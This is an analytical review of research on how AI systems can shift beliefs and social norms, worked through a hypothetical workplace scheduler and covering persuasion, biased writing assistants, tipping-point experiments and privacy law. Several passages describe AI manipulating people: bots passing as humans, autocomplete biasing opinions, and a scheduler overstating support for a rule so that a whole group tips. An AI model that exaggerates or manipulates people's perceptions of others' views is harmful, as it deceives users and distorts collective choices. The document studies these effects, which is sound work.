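An openly labelled bot had little influence in a field experiment on the discussion site Reddit. Oda, Makovi and colleagues (2026), in *A field experiment of social influence and behavioral contagion with bots*, used two accounts, one presented as a person and the other as a bot, to give users small awards for a post or comment. A short message praised the user's logic, empathy or moral integrity, or said that the award was a lottery prize. Across 2,442 observations, including a control group that got nothing, none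 of the awards made users more active over the next 12 hours. Lottery prizes from the bot seemed to make them slightly less active, though the researchers did not correct that result for the number of comparisons they made. Users were more likely to reply to the account presented as a person than to the bot.

These awards expressed one account's approval of one user. They didn't show anyone what most users do, so they are weak evidence about expectations. Still, the result fits earlier work on disclosure. *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines* (Yasseri, Cui and Mutzner, 2026) describes a 2019 experiment in which people played a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with a human or a bot and were told, truthfully or falsely, which it was. The bots were better than humans at getting people to cooperate, but lost this advantage when players knew they were playing with bots.

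When people don't know where an opinion comes from, they can't discount it because of its source. In *An experimental study of the influence of anonymous information* (2025), researchers promoted particular opinions without telling participants their source. Promoting the second most popular opinion made it overtake the most popular one in 70% of cases. A participant who later looked at the ranking would have seen a lead that the promotion had produced. Bots that pass for people might change empirical expectations in the same way on a larger scale.

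A scheduler is an unusual open participant because it decides how to divide something among people. If workers judged software by a separate standard, they would learn little from its rosters about how *people* should share late shifts. *Do people expect different behavior from large language models* (2026) tested something similar with the Dictator Game, in which one player decides how to split a sum with another. Participants considered the same split most appropriate whether a person or a language model made it, although their ratings of the possible splits differed somewhat between the two. This gives some reason to think workers would judge an AI roster by their ordinary rule and might therefore take it as an example of that rule.

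### Defaults and recommendations

A default is what happens when a person makes no choice. Suppose the request form enters a standard bid for anyone who leaves it blank, and 60 of the 100 workers leave it blank because they are busy. The noticeboard then shows 60 bids. A colleague who reads it can't see that these workers made no choice, and may conclude that most people have moved to the new system. If so, the default has changed what people do, and their visible behavior has then changed what others expect, without anyone having an opinion about fairness. The suggested tips on payment screens may have the same effect.

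Recommendations leave the choice with the user but can influence it considerably. *LLMs as Oracles* (2026) is about people who rely on language models to answer subjective questions about their own lives. In a preregistered experiment, 520 people discussed a decision they were unsure about with an AI system or with what they took to be a human. Those who talked to the AI relied on it more in this way, and people with warmer views of AI did so most. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, participants judged whether 12 faces looked more sad or more happy overall, then saw the answer of a deliberately biased AI system. When it disagreed with them, they switched to its answer 32.7% of the time. If a third of doubtful workers likewise switched to whatever a scheduler suggested, their colleagues would notice, though judging fairness is different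 from judging faces.

Recommendation systems can also select the evidence people use to infer a norm. *CogD-ML* used machine learning to predict who in Bangladesh intended to buy things through social media. Answers about other people's approval and family influence were among the best predictors, ahead of the buyers' own attitudes. According to the paper's discussion, a shopper often sees other people's enthusiasm because a ranking system showed it to her. Her belief about what others approve of may be badly wrong about the population even if it accurately reflects the posts she saw. A scheduler that displayed a few "popular swaps" each week would similarly influence which colleagues a worker took as typical.

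### Drafting the words in which people approve

An AI system that drafts a message can influence both the sender and the readers. Research first examined the effect on the sender. *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions* (Waldron, 2023) reports an experiment in which Maurice Jakesch and colleagues asked more than 1,500 people to write a paragraph on whether social media is good for society. Some had an autocomplete tool that the researchers had biased towards one side. They were twice as likely as people without the tool to write in favour of that side, and significantly more likely to say afterwards that they agreed with it.

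*Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues* (Williams-Ceci et al., 2026) extended this to other topics, including standardized testing, the death penalty and voting rights for people with felony convictions. In two preregistered experiments with 2,582 participants, attitudes again moved towards the tool's bias. Particle.news' *Biased AI Autocomplete Can Shift Opinions, Peer-Reviewed Study Finds* reports that the shift was roughly half a point on a five-point scale and occurred even in people who did not accept the suggested text. Warnings about bias made no meaningful difference.

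An AI suggestion can influence what someone writes even if they don't accept its text. In *Reactive Writers*, Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026) interviewed 19 people while replaying their writing sessions to them, and analysed the logs of 1,291 sessions. Suggestions appeared when writers paused, typically after two seconds, and often before they knew what they wanted to say. Writers began to judge the ideas on the screen instead of searching their memory for ideas, and then elaborated on those they agreed with. Topics in the suggestions were more likely to appear in the finished essay, even after the researchers accounted for text that writers had accepted word for word. The writers felt fully in control because they could always edit the result.

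AI's effect on readers may matter more for a norm than the effect on personal normative beliefs discussed so far, because people partly learn what their colleagues approve of by reading what they write. In *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*, Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) had 1,501 British adults write paragraphs about political proposals, and Claude, DeepSeek or ChatGPT write a version for each. The writers could edit the AI version until it reflected their opinion, but did so only 23% of the time, and they preferred it to their own paragraph in 63% of cases. Some 10,000 readers, who did not know that AI was involved, then rated both kinds of paragraph.

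With AI help, the same writers seemed 4.5 points more extreme and 7.8 points more confident on a scale of 0 to 100, and they also seemed more alike. Suppose the 70 workers who approve of seniority, many of them only mildly, use such an assistant to comment on the roster. A colleague reading their comments would see 70 apparently firm supporters with much the same reasons. She might be right about how many people support seniority but overestimate how much they would mind if she ignored it.

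Röttger and colleagues found this hard to prevent. Most writers disliked the idea of seeming more extreme, but warning them did not change how often they edited or how often they preferred the AI version. Telling the models to preserve the writer's position did not help either. The researchers then generated several drafts and used a trained model to select the one predicted to distort the writer's position least. This cut the exaggeration from 7.4 points to 3.4, but writers preferred the AI version in only 48.8% of cases, down from 58.9%, so developers who want people to like their product have little reason to adopt this method.

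In further experiments, readers trusted AI-assisted writers with slightly more money and found their paragraphs slightly more persuasive. But the readers judged individual writers. The researchers didn't ask them what share of the public they thought held each view, a belief that is closer to a normative expectation. One can reasonably infer from the results that readers would form a distorted picture of public opinion, but the study did not measure this.

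### Arguing for a rule

Costello and colleagues (2024) provided the best-known evidence that a chatbot can change firmly held beliefs. Short conversations reduced belief in conspiracy theories by 20% on average, and the effect lasted at least two months, according to *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026). A follow-up experiment with 955 people, *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, tested whether the effect depended on people thinking they were talking to a machine. The researchers told some participants that they were talking to an AI tool and others that it was a human expert. The conversations worked equally well in both groups, so the arguments themselves seem to have changed people's beliefs.

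Experiments on political attitudes may be a better guide than those on conspiracy theories to how AI could change a belief like "longest-serving first is fair", because a conspiracy theory makes factual claims that evidence can undermine. In *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, persuasive messages and conversations mostly moved attitudes by between 2.5 and 4 percentage points. Tailoring the message to the recipient, or letting her discuss it with the AI, was not demonstrably more persuasive than one generic message. Salvi and colleagues (2025) had more favourable results for tailoring. Tomašev and colleagues report that, in that study, GPT-4 with access to basic demographic information was more persuasive than human opponents 64.4% of the time. The two results need not conflict, because a tailored AI message could beat a human debater and still be little better than a generic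 AI message.

People may also move towards an AI system's views when it isn't trying to persuade them. In *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (2025), participants' agreement with the AI on questions of opinion rose by 15.2 percentage points after they saw its answer. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* found that AI was less persuasive in conversations about economic misconceptions when people suspected it of bias. Workers who saw the scheduler as speaking for management might be similarly resistant.

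Most of these experiments consist of one session, so they could overstate or understate the long-run effect. The warmth towards political opponents in Lira Luttges and colleagues' study was mostly gone after a week. In contrast, *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) found that people who talked to an AI designed to seek a relationship with them were no more inclined than others to think AI conscious after a single exposure, but became so with repeated use. Workers will see a scheduler's output every month, and its effect on their beliefs could fade or grow.

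### One system and many advisers

Before the scheduler arrived, a worker who wanted to know what people thought of seniority would have asked around, and the people she asked would have made different mistakes. If all 100 workers ask the scheduler instead, and it overestimates support for bidding, they all make the same mistake.

A standard formula from statistics shows how much this matters. Let σ be the typical size of an adviser's error and ρ the correlation between the errors of any two advisers, where 0 means that they are unrelated and 1 that they are identical. If n workers each consult an adviser and believe what they hear, and the errors are as likely to be high as low, the typical error in the group's average belief is

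σ × √(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n)

If σ is 20 percentage points and n is 100, the group's average is typically off by 20 points when everyone shares one adviser, but by only 2 points when advisers are independent, because individual errors largely cancel. Even a correlation of 0.1 raises the typical error to 6.6 points. Increasing the number of workers to 10,000 lowers it only to 6.3 points, compared with 0.2 points for independent advisers.

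Human advisers are not independent either. They read the same newspapers and repeat the same gossip, and the Riyadh men mostly guessed too low without using AI. AI advisers therefore differ from human ones in degree, but the difference could be large. Using several AI products might not reduce it much. In the study by Röttger and colleagues, models from three companies distorted readers' impressions in the same direction on nearly every measure, and no two models differed significantly in direction on any measure. Yasseri and colleagues raise a similar concern about groups, where several AI-assisted contributions may be less diverse than their number suggests. The Science News article *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* reports findings by Mor Naaman, who worked on the autocomplete experiments, and other researchers. It warns that many people using one biased model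 could shift a whole population's position.

Shared errors are also harder to detect. A worker who hears from the scheduler that bidding is popular may check with two colleagues. If they also heard it from the scheduler, she will think she has three sources when she has only one.

A system's messages can have more influence when people know that everyone uses it, just as a survey has more influence when managers read it out at a meeting. A worker could doubt that the scheduler's message is true and start bidding anyway because she thinks the others have read it and believe it. But unlike people at a meeting, a chatbot's users can't see what messages others get. They may assume that everyone gets the same message when each person's is different.

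Personal assistants could have another effect. Tomašev and colleagues model a population in which every user has an assistant that gradually learns her values and draws her back towards what it has learned. In each period, this influence changes her values by

α × (M − V)

where V stands for her current values, M for the assistant's picture of them, and α for the strength of its influence. Since M lags behind V, the assistant pulls her towards her own past. If a worker's approval of seniority has fallen from 70 to 50 on some scale, her assistant's estimate is still 70, and α is 0.2, the pull is 4 points back towards seniority. Such assistants could preserve a norm that people were ready to give up, which Tomašev and colleagues call value lock-in.

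Their model also includes social influence, which draws each user towards the average of her neighbours' *actual* values. It therefore doesn't account for people being wrong about what their neighbours value. If social influence worked that way, the Saudi men would have learned nothing from the chart.

### From private opinions to a group's norm

The AI experiments mostly tested people one at a time and asked for their own opinions. To study a norm, researchers would also want to know what participants thought their colleagues did and demanded, whether participants would follow the rule if they believed that others did, and what happened when people met. Lira Luttges et al. come closest because they measured beliefs about others, but only about the other political party. A Democrat's willingness to buy green products probably depends more on what she thinks other Democrats expect of her than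 on what she believes about Republicans.

Researchers could adapt the Saudi design to fill this gap. They would recruit whole workplaces and give some of them a chatbot that reported what the staff thought about a rule. Before and after, they would ask each worker what she thinks of the rule, what she guesses her colleagues do, and what she guesses they think people should do. In some of the workplaces with the chatbot, they would also tell everyone that all the staff were getting the same report. Months later, they would check who was following the rule.

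Even the Saudi experiment could not show what would have happened in a neighbourhood where every man had seen the chart and knew that the others had seen it too. The researchers showed the chart to about half of the men in the sample and compared them with the rest, many of whom had sat in the same rooms and lived in the same neighbourhoods. This was a good way to test how the information affected a man's choices.

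## How a small shift in beliefs can tip a whole group's norm

In Riyadh, the chart of true opinions raised the share of men who signed their wives up for the job service by 8.5 percentage points. The change was modest, and most of the men still took the gift card. But when people change their behaviour, others see it, and some of them may change too. Depending on the group, this stops after a few people or continues until everyone follows a different rule.

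### A cascade among 100 workers

In 1978 the sociologist Mark Granovetter and the economist Thomas Schelling each explained such processes with *threshold models*. In these models, each person has a threshold, which is the share of the group she must believe is doing something before she will do it too. Bicchieri's workers have different thresholds, because they differ in how many colleagues are "enough" for them.

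Suppose 10 of the 100 workers openly back bidding, no matter what the others do. Another 20 will join them once they believe 15% of the workforce backs it. Another 30 will join at 30%, and the last 40 at 55%. If everyone knows that the true figure is 10%, nobody else joins, and seniority could last for years.

Now suppose the scheduler reports that 15% back bidding, and the workers trust it. The 20 join, bringing the total to 30. Thirty percent is enough for the next 30, which makes 60, and 60% is more than enough for the last 40. All 100 now back bidding, although nobody's threshold has changed and nobody has heard an argument about fairness. The report was five points too high when it came out, but the error mattered only until the first 20 joined, because the true figures were then high enough to bring in everyone else.

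Only five of those 20 need to believe the report. Once they join, the true figure rises to 15%, and the other 15 will follow even if they never saw the report or didn't trust it. Five points is also a small error compared with the ones people actually make when guessing about others. The average guess in Riyadh was off by 24 points.

The *tipping point* is the share of people departing from a norm beyond which most of the rest follow. In this workplace it is 15%, so a report that overstates support for bidding by five points can establish bidding as the norm, though a report of 14% would have changed nothing. Correcting the report after the cascade would not bring seniority back, since everyone really does back bidding by then. A new false report would do so only if it put support below 15%, an error of more than 85 points. If it put support at 20%, 70 workers would drop out, but the remaining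 30 would be enough to start the cascade again.

The outcome can also depend on details nobody is likely to know. If the group of 30 had needed 31% instead of 30%, the same report would have brought in only 20 workers. A survey asking which rule people thought fairer would find no difference between the two workplaces.

Footbinding in China lasted a very long time and then collapsed quickly, as one would expect from such a model. *Data-informed modeling of the formation, persistence, and evolution of social norms* (Ye and Zino, 2024) reports that the Manchu government began trying to abolish the practice in 1665, yet the vast majority of women in northern rural counties still underwent it at the start of the twentieth century. It then disappeared within about 30 years. Stopping harmed a daughter's chances of marriage unless the family's neighbours stopped too. Nobody can rerun that history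 with a different number of objectors, so the best evidence on where tipping points lie comes from experiments.

### How large a committed minority has to be

The 10 workers who always back bidding are a *committed minority*, people who keep to an alternative convention whatever others do. Centola, Becker and colleagues (2018) tested how large such a minority has to be to change a group's convention in *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention*. They recruited 194 people online and placed them in 10 groups of 20 to 30.

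The groups played a naming game. In each round, the software paired the members at random and showed both partners a picture of the same face. Each partner typed a name for it, earning 10 cents if the names matched and losing 10 cents if they did not. Players saw only their own choices and their partners', and did not know how large the group was. Every group soon settled on one name.

Then a number of confederates in each group began entering a different name, such as "Mary", and kept entering it until the end. In five groups the confederates made up 21% of the members or less, and they failed, with an average of only 6% of the other players using the new name in the final round. In the other five groups the confederates made up between 25% and 31%, and most of the other players adopted the new name each time. In one pair of groups, a single extra confederate made the difference between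 failure and success.

Accounts differ about who the confederates were. Annenberg School for Communication's *Research Finds Tipping Point for Large-Scale Social Change* calls them "a coalition of activists", and Sierra Club's *How Many People Do You Need to Change the Culture?* describes them as new participants. The paper and supplement by Centola and colleagues say that "confederates" entered a preset name, but not whether people or programs typed it. The players couldn't have known either, because nothing distinguished a confederate from anyone else. The result should therefore apply to bots that pass for people, but not necessarily to a scheduler that everyone knows is software. Centola and colleagues mention research on China's "50 Cent Party", people who are given government incentives to join social media discussions anonymously and steer them away from grievances.

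The model used to explain the 25% figure assumes that each player remembers the last M names that partners have used and picks the most common one. It fitted the players' choices best when M was about 12, correctly predicting 80% of them.

If a quarter of the group are confederates, a player who remembers her last 12 rounds will usually have seen the new name about three times, which isn't enough to change her mind. But pairings are random, so about 1.4% of the time, seven or more of her last 12 partners will have been confederates. She then switches, at least for a while, so her own partners see the new name slightly more often and become more likely to switch too. If confederates are only 15% of the group, the chance of meeting that many is about 0.07%. Converts are then so rare that they go back to the old name before they have influenced many others.

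Chance runs matter more when memories are short. In the model, a minority of a little over 10% can tip the norm when memory length (M) is 4, but it takes about 40% when M is 100. Group size makes little difference between 20 and 100,000. If the same holds for late shifts, a workplace with high staff turnover should be easier to tip than one where most people have seen late shifts assigned by seniority for 10 years.

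Centola and colleagues say they do not expect the 25% figure to be universal, though people often cite it as a law of social change. Earlier theoretical models had put the figure anywhere from 10% to 40%. Estimates from studies of real change vary even more, from as little as 0.3% for some changes in language and society to 30–40% for conventions about gender in corporate leadership.

The model's tipping point is also sharp only over a long period. Any committed minority eventually wins, because its members never give up and everyone else can be persuaded, but below the tipping point this takes an extremely long time. In *Mobility, Memory, and Network Structure in Agent-Based Models of Convention Tipping*, Shymanski, Springer and Sen (2026) simulated committed agents moving around a network. In many configurations, the whole population eventually adopted the minority's convention, and it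 did so sooner when the committed agents moved more. The groups in Centola and colleagues' experiment played for 45 rounds on average. Human campaigners get tired or change jobs, but a scheduler that always slightly favours bidding could continue for years.

People's preferences between the two conventions also matter. In simulations by Centola and colleagues, a committed minority could still succeed when players earned twice as much from matching on the old name as on the new one. (The Annenberg release gives the impression that real participants received the higher payments.) When players earned twice as much from the new name, a minority of less than 10% was enough. So if a chatbot persuades workers that bidding is fairer, seniority may survive for now, but fewer people will be needed to overturn it.

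### Tipping a norm with a poll

Naming games carry no moral weight, and hardly anyone cares what a stranger's face is called. A rule about late shifts, however, benefits some people and hurts others, and people feel entitled to complain when others break it. *Predicting Social Tipping and Norm Change in Controlled Experiments* (Andreoni, Nikiforakis and Siegenthaler, 2020) tested something somewhat closer to such a rule by giving people a reason to want change and penalizing those who changed first.

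In one experiment, 1,020 students formed 54 societies, most with 20 members. In each period, the members met in random pairs and chose blue or green. At first everyone earned more from choosing blue, so blue became the norm in every society. Then, in each period, anyone who still preferred blue might start to earn more from green, until eventually everyone preferred green. But partners who chose different colours both paid a penalty. Each person's penalty was larger the more people in the society had chosen the other colour, so the first people to switch to green paid the most.

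The share of people who must have switched before it pays an ordinary member to follow is

0.5 − 0.5 × b/p

where b is what she gains by choosing the colour she prefers, and p is the maximum penalty for failing to conform. A simplified version shows where this comes from. If a share q of the others have moved to green, she can expect to pay p × (1 − q) in penalties for choosing green and p × q for choosing blue. Green is the better choice once b is at least as large as the difference, p × (1 − 2q), and solving for q gives the formula. If b is 14 cents and p is a dollar, the tipping threshold is 43%. Raising b to 40 cents lowers it to 30%.

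Some people will move earlier, because they think their example will speed up the change. Andreoni and colleagues represent this with γ, the number of rounds by which a person expects her own switch to bring the change forward. Her individual threshold is

0.5 − 0.5 × (1 + γ) × b/p

When b/p is 0.14, someone who expects to make no difference waits until 43% of the group has switched. Someone who expects to save one round switches at 36%, and anyone who expects to save more than about six rounds is willing to go first. Under plausible assumptions about how γ varies, the model predicts that societies will almost always change if the tipping threshold is below 35%, and that the chance of change quickly falls to zero above that.

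The researchers ran six societies in each of nine conditions.

| Condition | Tipping threshold | Societies that changed |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 43% | 0 of 6 |
| Larger benefit from changing | 30% | 6 of 6 |
| Smaller penalty | 23% | 5 of 6 |
| Participants set the penalty | 40% on average | 1 of 6 |
| Poll of preferences | 43% | 5 of 6 |
| Public information about preferences | 43% | 4 of 6 |
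| Smaller societies | 43% | 3 of 6 |
| Reward for leading the change | 43% | 3 of 6 |
| Faster feedback about behaviour | 43% | 1 of 6 |

The model correctly predicted the outcome in 23 of the 24 societies in the first four conditions. VoxEU's *Social tipping points and forecasting norm change* reports that the share of people choosing green never exceeded 20% in the baseline, even though in the end nearly everyone would have been better off if all had switched.

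The poll took place in period 14, when a clear majority was likely to prefer green, and let participants say which colour they preferred. Five of the six societies with the poll abandoned blue, compared with none in the baseline. The payments, penalties and tipping threshold were the same in both, so information alone had tipped the norm. Six societies is a small number, but a difference that large would seldom arise by chance.

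The poll added little new information, because everyone knew from the start how preferences would shift and how fast. By period 14, anyone could have worked out that most people preferred green. For the same reason, pluralistic ignorance can't explain why the baseline societies stuck with blue. The poll probably helped mainly by giving everyone, at the same moment, a reason to expect the others to switch. Andreoni and colleagues also conclude that interventions work best when they coordinate expectations.

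In the public information condition, the instructions described the preferences that had actually emerged in *other* societies, and this was enough to change the norm in four of the six societies. (VoxEU's summary gives 10 of 12 for this condition and the poll combined, but the working paper's figures add up to 9.) A report can therefore help to change a norm even if it is true, unsurprising and about a different group from the one reading it. If managers had the scheduler publish an accurate survey of the workforce every month, they would be doing much the same as the experimenters, whether or not they meant to.

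When participants got faster feedback, learning at once what others had chosen, only one society changed. In the others, people made fewer attempts to start a change than in the baseline, perhaps because they quickly saw that almost everybody was still choosing blue. Learning what others were doing discouraged change, whereas learning what they wanted had encouraged it. These two kinds of information correspond roughly to empirical and normative expectations, although wanting green isn't the same as thinking that others ought to choose it. In the workplace, a live board showing 10 bids and 90 seniority picks might protect the seniority norm just when a survey was undermining it.

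Participants also protected the old norm. When they could set the penalty for mismatches, they raised it over time. Even those who would have gained from a switch to green did so, apparently to avoid the costs of a messy transition. The first people to switch tended to be more tolerant of risk and to dislike conformity, and most would have earned more if everyone had stayed with blue. Such losses normally hold change back, but they would not stop software, which loses nothing by going first.

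The formula suggests that a large enough exaggeration of how many people have switched could move a group to a rule that most of its members like less, though the experiment did not test false reports or a change to something people liked less. For someone who prefers the old rule, b is negative, so her threshold is above 50%. If she would lose 14 cents by changing and the maximum penalty is a dollar, her threshold is 57%. She would switch if she believed that 60% of the others had, even though she would have preferred everyone to keep the old rule. Once everyone was following the new rule, no one would gain by going back alone.

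### When people refuse to follow

Andreoni and colleagues argue that their game has a moral side that naming games lack, because everyone ends up better off with green. But the players were attached to blue only because of the money, and other kinds of attachment to a norm can stop a cascade.

In *Group identities can undermine social tipping after intervention*, Ehret, Constantino and colleagues ran an experiment around the 2020 US presidential election with all-Republican or all-Democrat groups. Members chose between two options and earned money if they matched a randomly assigned partner. Once a group had settled on one option, the researchers changed the payments for half of its members so that they earned more by switching, whatever their partners did. The other half still earned money only for matching. If everyone switched, nobody would earn less than before and some would earn more.

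The two buttons showed neutral symbols, @ and #, in some groups and partisan images of a triumphant Trump or Biden in others. The images didn't affect anyone's payment. In the neutral groups, the change spread well beyond the people the researchers had paid to switch. This spillover averaged 69% of its maximum possible value. The researchers detected no spillover in the groups with partisan images. Those groups had agreed unusually quickly at the start, each on its own party's candidate. After the intervention they remained split, and members kept losing money on mismatches.

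Workers could form similar loyalties over how late shifts are assigned. If they came to see seniority as the union's rule and bidding as management's, the scheduler might persuade half of them but not the rest. They would then have no common rule, an outcome most of them like less than either seniority or bidding.

Ordinary differences in people's interests can have a similar effect. *Tipping pro-environmental norm diffusion at scale* argues that models in which everyone has the same preferences make tipping look easier than it is. If 25 of the last 40 workers in the example have long service and will never give up seniority, the false report of 15% still brings the total to 30 workers and then 60, but the cascade stops at 75. But differences between people can also help a cascade start. In Andreoni and colleagues' model, change is more likely when people vary more in how much difference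 they expect to make, because more of them are then willing to go first.

### Groups of language-model agents

If each of the 100 workers had a personal AI assistant to negotiate shifts for her, the assistants might settle on a rule among themselves. Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, tested whether language-model agents form conventions. They had agents play the naming game with letters of the alphabet instead of names, typically in groups of 24. An agent gained 100 points for a match and lost 50 for a mismatch. Its prompt included a record of its last few interactions but did not mention that it belonged to a group. Agents running each of the four models in the study, which date from 2023 and 2024, still settled on a common letter, and with three of the models they did so within about 15 rounds.

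The groups favoured certain letters even when individual agents did not. With no history, a Llama 3.1 agent choosing between Q and M picked each about half the time. After two mismatches, in which the agent played M and then Q while its partners played Q and then M, it next chose M 85% of the time. With the letters swapped, it chose Q only 45% of the time. Over many interactions, this imbalance made M the stronger convention. Testing agents individually, before they had interacted with others, would not have revealed the bias.

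Ashery and colleagues then added committed agents to groups that had already agreed on a letter. The share of committed agents needed to overturn the consensus ranged from 2% (one agent in a group of 48) to 67% (a majority), depending on the model and on which letter the group was using. Llama 3.1 groups that started with the weaker letter abandoned it without any committed agents.

In *Indirect tipping*, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026) found the same lopsidedness with other models and other sets of words. For some pairs of conventions, a very small committed group could move the population in one direction, while the reverse change took a majority or was impossible. For other pairs, the two directions were fairly balanced. How stable a convention is among such agents therefore depends on which rival it faces. A small committed group might move the workers' assistants from seniority to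 bidding, and they might then be very hard to move back.

These games don't always measure a social process. In *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026), six models reached a convention as early as the researchers' method could detect one. In the five with detailed records, the agents matched in all of the first 20 interactions, always on the first name in the list. They didn't need to learn from each other because they all began with the same habit. Ashery and colleagues avoided this problem by shuffling the list for every agent at every interaction.

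Most of this work also lets any agent meet any other. Before *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations* (2026), researchers had not measured the critical share of language-model agents on a network, where each agent deals only with certain others. In a workplace, the assistants of people on the same team would probably negotiate with one another far more often than with other assistants. The simulations by Centola and colleagues suggest that having few contacts lowers the tipping point only slightly, but their simulated players lacked the built-in preference for one name that language-model agents often have.

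Such results are better read as evidence of what a group of AI assistants might do when left to settle a rule among themselves than as forecasts about people. The agents' thresholds vary so widely largely because the models favour some letters or words. In the human groups that tipped at 25%, the researchers had chosen a rival name comparable to the established one, so neither had a built-in advantage. If AI assistants did settle a rule among themselves, workers who saw the resulting rosters could then take that rule for their workplace's norm.

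### People and AI agents in the same group

In *Collective patterns of social diffusion are shaped by individual inertia and trend-seeking*, Ye, Zino and colleagues (2021) put people and simple scripted bots in the same groups. Each of the 20 groups had 12 players, including two, three or four bots. In every round, players chose between two options after seeing what share of the others had picked each one in the previous round. The bots first helped establish one option as the status quo, then all switched to the other and stayed with it.

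In 16 of the 20 groups, every human player eventually switched to the new convention. The change was usually sudden. In three groups it came only after several rounds in which hardly anyone had switched, so a long period with little change did not mean that the old convention would last.

The rewards favoured the bots, though. A group earned its bonus only if everyone agreed, and the bots would not change their choice, so the human players could earn it only by joining them. Real committed minorities seldom have that much leverage. For example, a worker who keeps to seniority while some of her colleagues insist on bidding may still get the evenings she wants.

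Ye and colleagues found that players also followed trends. If all the others had just switched to an option, a player was 31 percentage points more likely to choose it, in addition to the effect of its existing popularity. People also tended to repeat their own last choice, which slowed the start of a change. In the researchers' model, a committed minority of more than 25% always succeeds, as in the earlier naming game, but a smaller one can succeed if the others follow trends strongly enough. A scheduler could therefore influence a norm by reporting growth. For example, if support for bidding had risen from 5% to 10% since spring, workers who would ignore those figures might be persuaded by hearing that support had doubled.

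Bots can affect a human group without promoting any particular outcome. In *Locally noisy autonomous agents improve global human coordination in network experiments*, Shirado and Christakis (2017) had 4,000 people play a colour coordination game in networks of 20, with bots taking three of the places in some networks. Bots that behaved slightly at random helped the people around them to coordinate. The experiment studied how groups first reach agreement, but it suggests that a few unpredictable participants can also help a group leave a pattern it is stuck in.

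Unlike scripted bots, which follow a fixed rule, a language model responds to what people say and adapts its wording. *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups* (2026) reports an experiment in which people and language-model agents played repeated description games in groups with different proportions of agents. The agents' effect did not simply grow with their number. The mix of people and agents also changed whose expressions the group adopted and what those expressions meant. The number of AI participants may therefore be a poor predictor of how far they will move a norm. The threshold models above require only that number, because they treat every participant who backs bidding as equally persuasive.

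## Evidence on resistance to change from privacy law and pricing

In the laboratory, a few stubborn players could overturn a convention within an hour or so, but the group had only just formed it and had little reason to care about it. People's ideas about police searches and fair prices are much older. In both fields, the standard depends partly on what people expect, and a powerful party, such as the state or a large company, can influence those expectations and may gain by doing so. An AI scheduler told to follow the workers' own standards would be in a similar position, so the evidence from these fields gives some indication of how far it could change those standards.

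### The Katz test and the charge of circularity

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution protects people against unreasonable searches, and police often need a warrant to conduct one. In *Katz v. United States* (1967), the Supreme Court considered whether agents who recorded a man's calls from a public telephone booth had searched him. Justice John Marshall Harlan proposed the test that courts have used since. Under this test, the government conducts a search when it intrudes on an expectation of privacy that a person actually has and that society is prepared to recognize as reasonable. If there is no such expectation, the police don't need a warrant.

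Judges and scholars have long complained that defining a search by people's reasonable expectations of privacy is circular. Reasonable people expect the privacy that courts have told them they have, so a court that relies on their expectations may only be relying on its own earlier rulings. The government can also change these expectations. If the police openly track everyone's car for years, people may stop expecting their movements to be private, and a court may then find that tracking isn't a search. The legal scholar Anthony Amsterdam pointed out that the government could lower everyone's expectations just by announcing on television every half hour that they were all under surveillance.

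In *Smith v. Maryland* (1979), the Supreme Court imagined a similar broadcast, announcing that police could enter homes without warrants. It said that judges should then set aside what people actually expect and ask what they ought to be able to expect. This would protect the right, but only if judges recognized that somebody had manipulated the public, which is harder without a broadcast.

The complaint also assumes that public expectations change quickly after court rulings. If expectations adjust within weeks, judges who consult a survey will mostly see the effects of their own rulings. But if the adjustment takes 30 years, judges can still learn from a survey that a recent ruling conflicts with what people think.

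### Surveys before and after a surprising ruling

In June 2014 the Supreme Court ruled in *Riley v. California* that police generally need a warrant to search the phone of someone they have arrested. Lower courts had often let police search phones without one, as they could search a wallet. The ruling was unanimous, surprised lawyers and led the evening news on two national networks. Two legal scholars had timed a survey for the weeks before the ruling, and they repeated it one week, one year and two years afterwards, with between 700 and 1,399 American adults each time.

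Participants read about an arrest and considered eight ways the police might search the arrested person's phone, such as looking at the list of recent calls. For each one, they rated whether the person would reasonably expect the police to do it and said whether the police would need a warrant. They answered the same questions about eight physical searches, which served as a comparison because *Riley* did not affect them.

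| | Two weeks before | One week after | One year after | Two years after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expectation of privacy in the phone (1 to 5) | 2.79 | 3.00 | 2.74 | 2.78 |
| Phone searches thought to need a warrant | 66% | 72% | 66% | 65% |
| Physical searches thought to need a warrant | 48% | 50% | 47% | 48% |

The small rise came entirely from the 40% of participants who said, a week after the ruling, that they had heard of it. On average, they thought 77% of the phone searches needed a warrant. Among those who had not heard of it, the figure was 68%, close to the level before the ruling. A year later, only 21% said they had heard of the ruling, and they no longer expected more privacy than other people did. Participants' views about tracking cars by GPS did not change, although many lawyers thought the Court's reasoning applied there too.

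The researchers also told participants about the ruling at the end of each later survey and asked the phone questions again. Among people who hadn't known about it, the share of searches thought to need a warrant rose 17 percentage points, from 67% to 84%, compared with a rise of 6 points in the population after a week of news coverage. The researchers give the larger figure little weight because people tend to repeat what a survey has just told them. Many experiments on AI persuasion have the same weakness, because they give people information and question them minutes later.

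The return to baseline is limited evidence of resistance to change. *Riley* gave people more privacy, but the charge of circularity is mainly about losing it, and the researchers accept that people might react differently to a loss. Few people are ever arrested, so someone who forgot the ruling would seldom be reminded of it. The questions were also about the law and the arrested person's expectations, so they could have missed a change in what participants thought *other Americans* believed, which is what changed after the marriage ruling.

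### A circle that mostly fails to close

Jacobi and Jaeger (2025), in *Katz's Imperfect Circle*, looked at a longer period and asked directly about other people's opinions. They conclude that critics understate the problem in one respect, because the circle can operate in more ways than critics usually discuss. Judges may mistake their own expectations for society's, and their rulings may then shape what society expects. Governments may lower expectations by intruding more, or take advantage of groups that already expect little privacy. Rulings can also protect too much, since if courts keep the police from using a new technology, the law may still treat its use as an intrusion after it has become commonplace. But they also conclude that critics overstate the problem, because rulings and police practice rarely seem to change what people think.

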